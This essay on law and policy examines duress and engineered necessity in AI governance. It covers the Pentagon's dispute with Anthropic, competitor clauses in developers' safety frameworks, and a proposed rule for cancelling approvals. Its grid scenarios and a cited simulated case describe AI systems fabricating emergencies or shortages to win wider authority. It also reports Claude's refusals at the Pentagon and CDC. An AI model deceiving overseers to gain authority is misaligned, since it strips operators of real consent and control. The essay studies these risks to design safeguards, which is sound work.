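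The government also has a reasonable worry about reliability. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Courthouse News mentions refusals at the Pentagon and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic says it can't access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on classified systems. But the military will want new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. As the majority put it, the Pentagon can't use AI systems that are "trapped in amber". An officer planning an operation doesn't want to discover halfway through that the model won't do a task. The government can make the same argument about contractors that rely on Claude for military work, since they reintroduce that uncertainty.

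Anthropic replies that the two disputed limits were contractual promises it had no technical means of enforcing after deployment, and that the Pentagon could stop buying if it disliked them. It objects that the Pentagon went outside the contract and treated a company that had said openly what it would not agree to with powers Congress created for saboteurs. It also objects to the speed, because the Pentagon decided on March 3 but did not explain its decision until March 19, so Anthropic could not respond beforehand.

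The reliability argument fits the Pentagon's demand poorly. If the danger was that Claude's training makes it refuse orders, agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not have removed it, because signing would not itself have changed the training. Yet the Pentagon was ready to keep Claude, and to use it more widely, if Anthropic signed. The government could answer that a supplier willing to sign would also adjust its training, and that the refusal was a sign of how Anthropic might behave in a crisis. This answer has some merit, especially after the exchange about Venezuela, but it means that the label rested largely on the company's attitude. Since signing would have removed the label, it also looks a lot like leverage to get Anthropic to sign.

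The majority held that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, which defeated the claim of retaliation for speech. But the same finding confirms that refusing carried a penalty, which is where an argument about duress would start. The separate holding that the statute allowed the exclusion protects the government, though not conclusively, since a threat to do something lawful can occasionally amount to duress.

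The measures should be judged separately because each has a different baseline. Anthropic had no claim to the Pentagon's continued business, so the threat to end the contract was hard bargaining, however large the sum. Excluding Claude from other companies' defence work is defensible if the worry about reliability was genuine, though the courts may take years to settle whether the statute permits it. The order to contractors is the hardest to defend, because a missile manufacturer's use of Claude to answer customer emails poses no obvious danger to its missiles.

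The government's lawyers did not defend that order as Hegseth had announced it. They told the court, among other things, that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A threat puts pressure on people as long as they believe it, whether or not the person making it has the power to carry it out, so this concession would have come too late for a company that gave in after reading Hegseth's post.

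If Anthropic had signed on February 27 and later asked a court to cancel the agreement, it would have had to show that an improper threat, rather than the prospect of losing a large customer, was a significant cause of its decision, and that it had no reasonable alternative. A lawsuit was one alternative, but Lin's first order came almost four weeks after the deadline. Anthropic estimates its losses from the label in the billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April the D.C. Circuit called the risk "relatively contained", but it was weighing that risk against military needs during an active conflict.

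Anthropic held out, which is some evidence that refusal was a reasonable option for it. It had plenty of other customers and could afford a long legal fight. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might have had no choice but to sign, in which case nobody would have tested the threat in court.

### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on the night of February 27. OpenAI says the contract permits all lawful purposes but also records principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility for the use of force. After criticism, the two parties added more explicit wording on surveillance within days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems earlier in the week of OpenAI's announcement.

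This is not enough to presume duress. A developer may want the revenue, believe that elected governments should decide how to use lawful tools, or think that it can better protect its principles as a party to the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The brief is evidence of what some staff thought, but not of why OpenAI signed.

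Anyone who signs after February 27 has seen what happened to a company that refused. On Dougherty's account, that knowledge can undermine consent even if the Pentagon never mentions a penalty. Henderson makes much the same point in warning about Anthropic's replacement. Applying this to a particular company requires knowing what it asked for before the deadline and what it gave up afterwards. A developer that had never wanted limits on military use lost nothing by agreeing to have none. If another had insisted on Anthropic's two limits until February 27 and dropped them that evening, its internal records might show whether it did so under pressure.

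### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that requires stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. Several of these frameworks give competition as a reason for doing less.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause on competitive pressure. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework are vaguer, and warn that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether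 others adopt similar ones.

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a comparable footnote. If a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. A new version in February 2026 went further. It dropped the commitment to hold back whenever Anthropic's own safeguards fell short, and separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic published this version on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but the policy deals with catastrophic risks and was separate from the two contract limits.

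Such clauses rest on two arguments. The first is that a developer adds little risk by releasing a system when an equally dangerous one is already available. The second is that a careful developer that falls behind loses its influence over customers, researchers and governments, and leaves the field to careless developers.

The first argument can be true of every developer and still lead to a bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unsafe release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, and that each later one adds half a percentage point. Six more developers can each say honestly that they have barely changed the risk, but together they have raised it from 5% to 8%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk doesn't clearly prevent this, because it applies to one developer's change at a time. The promise to stay more protective than the rival helps more, but it ties the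 standard to the least careful developer, which may lower its own standard again.

The second argument is harder to test. It depends on what a developer does with its influence, and any developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to believe it.

### Who makes the race

A developer that cites competition is claiming necessity, so it matters whether the race would continue without that developer. In the invented payoffs below, where higher is better, two equally matched developers can end up racing for different reasons.

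| Payoff to each developer | Both keep safeguards | It keeps them, the rival drops them | It drops them, the rival keeps them | Both drop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race driven by advantage | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Race driven by fear | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, each developer does better by dropping its safeguards whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its safeguards, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival drops them. Reassurance won't help, so the developers need somebody who can enforce a limit on both. In the second row, each prefers to keep its safeguards as long as the other does. They race only because each expects the other to, so reliable information about each other's safeguards could stop them.

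The wording of a competitor clause therefore matters. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that a rival has actually released an unprotected system, which prevents a rumour from starting a race. Anthropic's old footnote could also apply when a rival was about to cross the threshold. Two developers with that rule could each drop their safeguards because they expected the other to do so, making both expectations correct.

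A race is external to a developer if its rivals would proceed in the same way whatever it did. This may be true for a small company years behind the leaders, but it is much less plausible for a leading developer, whose releases set the pace for everyone else. A leading developer can also intensify the race by announcing aggressive schedules or by lobbying against rules that would have bound its rivals too. None of the competitor clauses includes a test of whether the developer contributed to the situation it relies on, although international law applies this test to a state that pleads necessity. A strict version would prevent every leading developer from relying on these clauses, since all of them have contributed something. It would be more workable to disqualify those that opposed a feasible common limit and then cited its absence.

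### Pressure without a single author

Competition alone isn't duress, even when it leaves a developer with no attractive option. Rivals are usually entitled to release their products, so the developer's position is much like that of the patient with appendicitis.

Competitive pressure differs from coercion under Garnett's conditions, even if many lawful acts can add up to pressure as severe as any threat. A coercer gets people to act for the coercer's own reasons. Rival developers don't want Anthropic or OpenAI to relax their safeguards, and would probably gain if a competitor slowed down. No one is using the race to get safeguards relaxed, so there is no one to take the benefit back from. Still, victims of a bad market can be as desperate as victims of a robber, and that similarity is important on Feinberg's approach, which measures coercion by the pressure on the victim.

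The situation changes if somebody arranges or exploits the competition. A government would be inventing a need if it falsely told each developer that the others had already accepted its terms. Developers would be creating one if they secretly agreed to drop their safeguards together and then each cited the others to its regulator. It would not matter in either case that the pressure appeared to come from the market.

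The requester may also work inside the company. A board or safety committee usually has to approve any weakening of safeguards, and it usually learns about competitors from the executives who want to release the model. Suppose these executives have heard only a rumour, but tell the board that a rival will launch an unprotected system on Friday. The executives, not the rival, have then put the board in the position of the director in variant C, deciding under a deadline based on a report that nobody else has checked.

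## A rule for cancelling approvals obtained under engineered duress

Suppose the board later learns that the rival never planned a launch. It will want to know whether it can withdraw its approval and who bears the cost, as will a grid operator that discovers who drained its reserves. Existing law gives only partial answers, so the following rule is a proposal that borrows from it but is not itself the law anywhere. An approval is voidable if:

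1. the requester, or someone whose conduct counts as the requester's, improperly created or worsened the need for it, or invented the need;
2. the need contributed to the decision to approve; and
3. the approver had no reasonable alternative to approving, or was misled about the need.

The rule covers approvals of every size, from a user's click to a regulator's licence. The principles for commercial contracts from UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, are similarly broad. They extend their rules on threats and fraud, with suitable changes, to one-sided declarations.

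### What the conditions require

The rule rests mainly on the idea that nobody should gain from a situation they wrongly brought about. UNIDROIT applies this idea to contracts, where a party can't rely on a condition it brought about in bad faith. Suppose the operator had agreed in advance that the system would take over whenever reserves fell below 5%. A vendor that drained them to 4% couldn't use that agreement to put the system in control. It would be odd if the vendor could get the same result by draining the reserves and then having a tired director sign an approval at two in the morning.

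The word "improperly" excludes ordinary selling from the rule. Conduct is improper if it is wrong in itself, such as breaking a contract to maintain the reserves, or if it is wrong as a way of getting an approval. UNIDROIT defines unjustified threats similarly. A battery owner may sell its power to anyone, but selling it to black out a city and obtain a signature is improper. A vendor does not act improperly by withholding a discount it never owed. A vendor that neglected the reserves through incompetence has acted improperly if it owed the operator their upkeep, but the rule also requires that the neglect was a substantial cause of the shortage.

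This extends the rule beyond engineered necessity, since the operator doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted the approval when the reserves fell. In the UK Supreme Court's airline case, Lord Burrows would have required both deliberate conduct and bad faith. But a company's state of mind is hard to prove, and an AI system's may be impossible to prove. The rule doesn't need proof of intent because a careless requester loses only a permission it had no prior right to, though intent should still affect how much the requester pays.

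For the same reason, a false report should count as an invented need even if a faulty sensor produced it. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state get out of a treaty because of an honest error about a fact essential to its consent, unless the state contributed to the error or had reason to suspect it. A similar exception makes sense here, so that an operator can't cancel an approval because of a false alarm caused by its own meter.

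The need should only have to be one of the approver's reasons, as with threats of violence in contract law. Directors rarely sign for a single reason, and a requester that added improper pressure shouldn't benefit from doubt about whether they would have signed without it. But if the operator's board had freely approved the 90 days on Monday, and the director was only completing the paperwork when the reserves ran out on Thursday, the shortage wasn't a reason for the approval.

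Whether the director had a reasonable alternative depends on what was possible in the time available. Calling in off-duty controllers who live an hour away isn't a reasonable alternative if the lights will go out in twenty minutes. An approver who was misled, like the director in variant C, doesn't have to show a lack of alternatives.

The third condition needs an exception for private threats, because it would otherwise let an approval stand whenever the director could reasonably have refused. The operator should be able to cancel any approval that a requester obtained by threatening or bribing the person who signed it, however weak the threat.

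### Who has to prove what

The operator will seldom have the evidence to prove that the vendor improperly caused or invented the need. In the grid example, the vendor's system measures the reserves, writes the logs and controls what appears on the director's screen. The operator should therefore have to show only that the vendor stood to gain, that it controlled either the reserves or the information about them, and that there is some specific sign of trouble, such as a gap in the records. The vendor would then have to show that it probably did not improperly cause or invent the need.

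A vendor should find this fairly easy if it has complete records that outsiders can check, and will usually fail if it has lost or deleted them. This gives every vendor a reason to keep its records. An honest vendor will sometimes lose its authority because a disk failed, but it can apply again and keeps a fair payment for the help it gave.

If the vendor can't clear itself, a tribunal should presume that the need contributed to the approval. The operator should still have to prove that it lacked a reasonable alternative, since it knows which staff and suppliers it could have called. The burden of proof shouldn't shift to a requester that controls neither the need nor the evidence. For example, a regulator that holds all the records and wants to cancel a start-up's licence should have to prove its whole case.

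### Who may cancel, and until when

The director, a successor or a superior may cancel the approval, because the power to cancel belongs to the role. But the director may still be afraid of the vendor or embarrassed to admit a mistake. The operator may want to keep an approval obtained under duress because the system saves it money, while the people whom a failure would harm have no say. An independent oversight body, such as an energy regulator, should therefore be able to cancel approvals that put the public at serious risk, and anyone affected should be able to ask it to do so. The body does not need this power over private decisions that pose no such risk, such as letting an AI assistant sort one's own mail.

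Cancelling an approval should require only a written notice with reasons. UNIDROIT likewise lets a party cancel a contract by notifying the other side. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that wants to get out of a treaty must normally wait at least three months for objections. A wait that long would use up nearly all of the director's 90-day authority.

UNIDROIT requires notice within a reasonable time after a party learned the relevant facts or became able to act freely. An engineered need often involves both concealment and pressure, so the period should start only when the approver knows the facts and is free to act on them. If the shortage ends on day 2, the operator discovers on day 20 that the vendor drained the reserves, and the vendor controls the reserves until day 30, the period starts on day 30. A regulator could fix its length, say at 60 days, to avoid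 disputes about what is reasonable. The oversight body needs its own 60 days from when it learns the facts, because the operator might otherwise let the period run out to protect the vendor.

Under UNIDROIT's rules, a party can also lose the right to cancel by confirming the contract, including through its conduct. With AI systems, conduct is weak evidence of confirmation, because an operator that has lost half its night-shift staff will keep using the system whatever it thinks of the vendor, and people confirm software prompts out of habit.

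Ratification should therefore require a written decision by someone with authority who knows how the need arose and could realistically say no. The decision should state which powers continue and until when. A director who gave in to a private threat shouldn't sign it, and the operator's ratification shouldn't bind the oversight body where the public is at serious risk. The right to cancel would still lapse after 60 days of silence, so the vendor wouldn't have to wait indefinitely.

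### Why an AI system's conduct counts as its developer's or deployer's

An AI system can't own anything or pay compensation, and it exercises any authority it has for somebody else's business. If the law attributed its conduct to nobody, a vendor could keep the benefit of a false alarm raised by its system because no employee had ordered it. Vendors with the least control over their systems would then have the strongest legal position.

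Air Canada once made a similar argument. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

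The committee was analysing a California bill to rule out this kind of defence, although it knew of no defendant who had used one successfully. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about an AI system's role, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law concerns compensation for harm and doesn't settle whether an approval stands, but the same reasoning applies to both.

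It is harder to decide which company should answer for the system. One firm may train the model, another may build the agent, and a third may set its goals. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that making providers disclose information doesn't adequately address it.

When deciding whether to cancel an approval, we can largely avoid the problem by holding the system's conduct against whichever party relies on the approval, even if that party was not at fault. A vendor that wants to keep the 90 days has to accept responsibility for the report that led to them. This rule would also apply whether or not a person had directed the system, which outsiders could not establish in the matplotlib case. When awarding compensation, a court should divide the cost according to who could have prevented the conduct. The developer might pay most if its tests had shown that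 the model fabricated emergencies. The deployer might pay most if it had told the model to win more autonomy by any means.

If a vendor couldn't have foreseen what its system would do, that is a reason to limit damages, but not to let the vendor keep the permission. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the UN trade law commission's template for legislation on contracts that software forms or performs, likewise treats attribution and unexpected actions in separate articles.

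The requester and the approver sometimes belong to the same organisation. If the operator built its own system, the department that runs it is the requester, and the board may cancel an approval that was based on the system's false report. The approver may also be an AI agent, as in the simulated cluster where a restricted agent invented an emergency to get wider access. In that case, the people responsible for the approving agent should be able to cancel the approval.

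### Why voidable is better than void

A stricter rule would make these approvals void. The Vienna Convention does this for treaties obtained through the most serious pressure on governments, but it treats fraud and corruption more like grounds for cancellation.

| Ground | Effect | Can part of the treaty or approval survive? | Can later acceptance save it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, or corruption of a state's representative (Articles 49 and 50) | The wronged state may have its consent treated as invalid | Yes | Yes, including by conduct |
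| Coercion of a representative (Article 51) | The consent has no legal effect | No | No |
| Illegal threat or use of force against a state (Article 52) | The treaty is void | No | No |
| Proposed rule for AI approvals | The approval is voidable | Yes | Yes, by written ratification or once the time limit passes |

Article 51 covers threats much like blackmail over a director's affair. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the Convention is based, mentions threats to harm a representative's family or to ruin a career "by exposing a private indiscretion". It also cites the pressure put on President Hácha and the foreign minister of Czechoslovakia in 1939 to sign a treaty that made Bohemia and Moravia a German protectorate. They faced personal pressure as well as threats against their country.

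The Commission had two reasons for making treaties void when a state obtained them by force. First, every state, not just the victim, has an interest in the ban on force. Second, once the victim is free, it should have "full legal equality" with the other state when it decides whether to keep the arrangement, which it would do in effect by making a new treaty.

Both reasons apply to AI approvals. The public has an interest in who controls the grid, and an operator reconsidering an approval obtained under duress should be as free to decide as if the vendor were asking for the first time. The proposed rule addresses these concerns by letting an oversight body cancel such approvals and by making ratification almost as demanding as a new approval.

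Making the approval void would cause confusion while the facts were still in dispute, because nobody can tell variant C from variant A at two in the morning. A controller who suspected fraud could ignore the system's orders while a colleague who trusted the vendor carried them out. If the approval is voidable, everyone knows that the system has authority until someone entitled to cancel the approval does so.

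Treating an approval as void need not make everything the system did in the meantime unlawful. Under Article 69 of the Convention, acts that a state performed in good faith before anyone challenged the treaty don't become unlawful merely because the treaty was invalid. The state responsible for the coercion can't claim this protection. The proposed rule should copy both parts, so that controllers who followed the system's orders acted lawfully, but a vendor that drained the reserves can't use the cancelled approval as a defence if it is sued.

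The Commission also defined coercion narrowly, as the threat or use of force, although some members wanted to include a threat "to strangle the economy of a country". Most pressure on people who approve AI systems is economic or operational, so it too would fall outside Article 52.

The drawback of voidability is that somebody has to act to cancel the approval. If the director stays silent and the oversight body never hears of the case, an approval obtained under duress remains in force unless it lapses by itself. An approval that someone forged, or gave without authority, should still be void.

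### How the rule decides the six variants

| Variant | Can the operator cancel? | What happens to the 90 days of authority? |
|---|---|---|
| A: a storm causes the shortage | No | It stands, and the operator may revoke it under its terms |
| B: the vendor threatens to cut off a service it owes | Yes, unless the director could reasonably have refused | It ends, and the vendor must keep supplying the service |
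| C: the system reports a shortage that doesn't exist | Yes | It ends as soon as people can safely take over |
| D: the vendor or its system ran down the reserves | Yes, if this was improper | It shrinks to what the shortage requires, then ends |
| E: an outside attacker causes the shortage | Not under the three conditions | It stands, unless the attacker demanded the signature |
| F: the operator can no longer run the grid by hand | Only if the vendor improperly made leaving impractical | If so, it ends in stages; if not, the operator can only use its ordinary right to revoke |

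This rule isn't the right remedy in variant A, because the vendor didn't cause the storm. But 90 days of authority may seem too much to demand for one night's work, and UNIDROIT has a separate rule for a party that takes unfair advantage of someone's "urgent needs" and gains an excessive advantage. Under that rule, the operator could cancel the term or ask a court to adapt it, which is roughly the relief that salvage law gives ships in distress.

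Variant F is the hardest to decide because a vendor's honest success and deliberate entrapment can leave the operator in the same position. The best evidence of entrapment is usually a specific step that helped the vendor only by making it harder for the operator to leave, such as withholding operating records that the contract required the vendor to share.

The same conditions apply outside the grid. The board that approved a release because of its executives' false rumour may cancel its approval, since the executives requested the approval and misled the board. A board that relaxed safeguards because rivals really were racing ahead may not cancel, unless its own company improperly helped to cause the race. A developer that accepted a government's terms for fear of an unlawful ban on its products could cancel if it had no reasonable alternative, but not if it feared only losing the government's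 business.

### When to suspend an approval during a review

A review may take days, and the reviewer has to decide what the system may do in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the need was invented, H the harm of leaving a tainted approval in force during the review, and C the cost of suspending a genuine one. Leaving the approval in force does harm only if the need was invented, so its expected cost is pH. Suspending it does harm only if the need was genuine, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. The reviewer should therefore suspend if:

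pH > (1 − p)C

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

p > C / (H + C)

If H is 10 and C is 2 on the same scale, the threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17. At p = 0.1, leaving the approval in force has an expected loss of 1 and suspending it has an expected loss of 1.8, so the system should keep its authority. Suppose the reviewer then finds a gap in the reserve records and raises p to 0.3. The expected losses are now 3 and 1.4, so the reviewer should suspend the approval.

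The test takes its form from Posner's (1986) opinion in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor, which wanted a court to keep the contract in force until trial. Posner, a federal appeals judge, weighed the harm of wrongly refusing such an order against the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplying each harm by the probability of that error. He offered the formula as an aid to thinking rather than a new legal standard, and accepted that judges usually can't put numbers on the factors. He also allowed judges to include harm to third parties, which is essential here because a blackout or a badly run grid mostly hurts the public.

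H and C should cover only harm during the review that money can't easily repair afterwards. A vendor's lost fees count for little, since the operator can pay them later. Someone other than the vendor should make the estimates, because the vendor gains from a high C and a low p.

A low threshold means that the reviewer will often suspend genuine approvals. Among approvals with exactly a one-in-six chance of resting on an invented need, five of every six suspensions would be mistakes. The threshold is set this low because each mistaken suspension does only a fifth as much harm as leaving a tainted approval in force. Checking first is better when it can be done quickly. An independent reading of the reserves, for example, might take ten minutes and move p close to 0 or 1.

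### Narrowing the authority when the need is real

The suspension test doesn't work in variant D because it assumes that nobody needs a system whose approval was tainted. Under the test, the expected harm from suspending the system falls to zero as p approaches 1. This is correct if the vendor invented the shortage. But if the shortage is real, suspending the system may black out the district even when the vendor's guilt is certain.

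Suppose the vendor has admitted draining the reserves, but the shortage is real. Leaving the system's full authority in force has an expected harm of 10, and suspending it during the shortage has an expected harm of 12. The reviewer could instead let the system start generators and cut supply only while the shortage lasts, and put someone else in charge of the reserves. If the system's continued role has an expected harm of 1 and slower operation under the restrictions adds another 1, the total is 2. These figures are invented, but narrowing the authority will usually be best when the reviewer can separate what the patients need tonight from what the vendor wanted for the next three months.

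UNIDROIT also allows partial cancellation if the problem affects only some terms and it is reasonable to keep the rest. The Vienna Convention forbids partial cancellation of coerced treaties. A good argument for this is that a coercer shouldn't keep any part of what it extracted. Narrowing an approval can respect this concern if the system acts only as the operator's caretaker and the vendor has no right to the authority that remains.

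A reviewer should therefore first check whether the shortage is real, which an independent meter can show quickly. If it isn't, the suspension test applies, with p close to 1. If it is, and there are signs that the vendor caused it, the reviewer should narrow the authority and investigate the cause afterwards.

### Innocent parties and acts that nobody can undo

In variant E, the attacker may have demanded the director's signature without the vendor's knowledge. UNIDROIT's rules, like the American ones, would let an innocent vendor that had already installed equipment keep all 90 days.

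For AI approvals, it would be better to let the operator cancel the remaining weeks once it has told the vendor about the threat, and to require the operator to repay what the vendor reasonably spent. This goes beyond the three conditions, since the vendor did nothing wrong. But the operator can compensate the vendor for its equipment, and if the approval stayed in force, the public would bear the risk of an authority that nobody freely granted.

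Cancellation under UNIDROIT's rules is retroactive, and each side returns what it received. This is reasonable between the operator and a vendor that engineered the need, but not for others who may have relied on what the system did, such as a factory that rearranged its shifts around the system's instructions. For everyone except the operator and the vendor, cancellation should take effect only from the date of notice.

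Cancelling an approval near the top of the chain affects even more people. By the time a developer's board cancels the release of a model, hundreds of deployers may have built services on it. They should normally get time to switch to another model, unless the original is so dangerous that even a short delay would be reckless.

When an effect can't be reversed, UNIDROIT's rules require payment instead, if that is reasonable. Suppose the vendor in variant D supplied emergency power worth $200,000, but the shortage it caused cost the operator $500,000. The vendor would owe the difference, $300,000. If the vendor's model was trained on the operator's data, deleting the data may not remove what the model learned, and the closest substitute for reversal may be a payment or a ban on using that model elsewhere.

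Cancelling some approvals would achieve almost nothing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer's board can't recover those copies by withdrawing its permission. Damages might still deter a requester from engineering such an approval, but no payment would be adequate if the model then helped someone cause a catastrophe, so protection against that has to come before the release.

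### Objections to the rule

Businesses need to know that an approval will last. A vendor may hire staff and buy equipment for a 90-day contract, and lenders may refuse to finance the vendor if the operator can later allege duress. International lawyers similarly worried that states would invent claims of coercion to escape treaties. The International Law Commission replied that a ground for invalidity limited to illegal force was no easier to abuse than other grounds. The rule for AI approvals covers much more than force, so that reply doesn't apply to it.

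The International Law Commission's debates suggest a better safeguard, which is to require an independent tribunal to hear disputes. In the Commission's *Summary record of the 827th meeting* (1966), a speaker objected that the proposed article would void unspecified categories of treaties without any machinery for deciding impartially what counted as coercion. The same objection would apply strongly to this rule if the operator could judge its own claim. A legislature that isn't willing to create such a tribunal shouldn't adopt the rule.

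An honest vendor can also protect itself by letting an outsider measure the reserves, asking for no more authority than the emergency requires, and seeking written ratification once the danger has passed. Ratification could give the vendor certainty within days. Some uncertainty would remain where the public is at serious risk, because the oversight body could still intervene, and vendors would probably charge more as a result.

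An operator might also allege duress to escape a bad bargain. It has little reason to do so unless revoking the authority would otherwise mean paying the vendor a large fee. Requiring that the vendor contributed substantially to the shortage prevents the operator from relying on a trivial maintenance failure. The operator should also pay for mistaken suspensions. In the stapler case, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the court's order proved wrong. A similar bond would discourage baseless claims, but it has to be small enough that a frightened operator can still afford to complain.

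New governments may be tempted to cancel their predecessors' approvals by claiming that a company obtained them through engineered duress. They can often change policy openly instead, and pay compensation where the law requires it. A false claim of duress would let them avoid paying, so the tribunal must be independent of both the government and the company.

The rule could also do harm in a real emergency, either by delaying approval or by leading to a mistaken suspension. Delay is the smaller danger because the director doesn't have to investigate anything before signing, and may find it easier to approve quickly knowing that the operator can cancel later. A mistaken suspension is the greater danger, but the test makes it less likely because C is high when lives depend on the system. If H is 10 and C is 40, the reviewer should suspend only if the chance that the need was invented is above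 80%. A vendor can exploit the test by making its system hard to remove, which raises C and makes suspension less likely. The operator can limit this effect only by keeping some ability to run the grid without the system.

The lawyers who doubted the treaty rule also feared it would be useless, because the threat that forced a state to sign would also force it to comply. The Commission answered that the United Nations provided a framework in which the rule could work. A grid operator may have no comparable support. If the vendor holds the only working controls, cancelling the approval can change who is liable for the next blackout, but the vendor's system will still operate the switches.

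## Safeguards that make cancellation possible

Even an operator that can take back its switches gets only limited protection from a right to cancel. It may never discover that the vendor engineered the shortage, and if it does, the vendor may already have had its authority for weeks. Let T be the length of the grant in days, t the day on which the operator cancels it, and d the chance that the operator discovers what happened. If the benefits accrue evenly and the vendor keeps what it gained before the cancellation, it can expect to keep this share of them:

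1 − d(1 − t/T)

The part in brackets is the fraction of the grant left on day t, which the vendor loses only if the operator discovers that the shortage was engineered. Suppose the chance of discovery is 50%, and the operator would then cancel a 90-day grant on day 30. On average, the vendor keeps 1 − 0.5 × 2/3, or two thirds, of the grant's value. If the whole grant is worth $900,000, engineering the shortage still brings in an average of $600,000. A penalty would have to reach $1.2 million to offset that gain, because the vendor would pay it only half the time.

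If the authority lapses after 3 days, with a 20% chance that the operator renews it for the other 87, the vendor keeps on average 3/90 + 0.2 × 87/90, or about 23%, even if nobody discovers anything. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

| Arrangement for a 90-day grant | Share of the benefit the vendor can expect to keep |
|---|---|
| Even chance of discovery, cancellation on day 30 | 67% |
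| Even chance of discovery, cancellation on day 10 | 56% |
| Even chance of discovery, and the vendor then repays everything it gained | 50% |
| Lapse after 3 days, 20% chance of renewal, no discovery | 23% |
| Lapse after 3 days, 20% chance of renewal, and an even chance of cancellation on day 30 | 16% |

Short grants work less well if the vendor gains most in the first few days, for instance by copying the operator's data or getting the operator to move controllers to other jobs. They also work less well if renewal is likely, since a vendor with a 95% chance of renewal keeps about 95% of the benefit.

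### Automatic lapse

An authorization that expires automatically protects the operator even if the director is too frightened or embarrassed to complain. The expiry date should be set in software that the vendor doesn't control, such as the operator's own system for issuing credentials. The main drawback is that in a long emergency, a system that stops on the third night could black out the district. The software should therefore warn the controllers several hours ahead, so that they can take over or get a renewal.

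Temporary permissions tend to remain in place if they have no expiry date. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells security products, so he has an interest in saying this, but governments' emergency powers have also tended to remain in place.

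The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergency powers from lasting longer than the emergencies that justified them. *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2024) traces the Act to a senator's discovery that the government was using an emergency declared in 1950, for the Korean War, to fight in Vietnam. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

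Renewal soon became routine. By May 2024, presidents had declared 79 emergencies under the Act, and 43 were still in force. The average emergency had lasted close to a decade. Congress should have held more than 90 reviews, but before 2019 its members introduced only one resolution to end an emergency. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to end one.

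In September 2026, President Trump renewed the national emergency declared after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the 25th annual renewal in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Goitein notes that presidents have used it to call up reservists for the Iraq War and to address a shortage of Air Force pilots.

Even missed deadlines have had little effect. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, an emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because it was renewed late, but it has continued since. Another, concerning Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but the president had already declared a new emergency that protected the same property.

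This record is less alarming than the totals suggest. Presidents declared 72 of the 79 emergencies mainly to impose economic sanctions, a practice that Congress has largely accepted. Goitein, who wants to reform the Act, finds that presidents have generally shown restraint and have never used nearly 70% of their available powers. But the record clearly shows that expiry dates do little if the person who holds a power can also renew it.

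### Renewal by people who are not under pressure

Most proposals for reforming the Act would stop the president from renewing an emergency without Congress. Two bills from 2024, backed by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. If Congress didn't, the president couldn't declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Article One Act* (2026) would end an emergency after a year unless Congress approved a renewal by law. Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) also calls for new limits. These include closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

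The ban on repeated declarations also matters for AI approvals, because a vendor whose three-day authority has lapsed could otherwise report another shortage on day four and ask the director to sign again.

Requiring a legislature's approval does not guarantee that emergency powers will end quickly. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a 12-day state of emergency, and its parliament kept extending it until 2017. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each extension harder to pass than the last. A simple majority of the legislature could keep emergency powers in force for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the following two 70%, and any later extension 80%.

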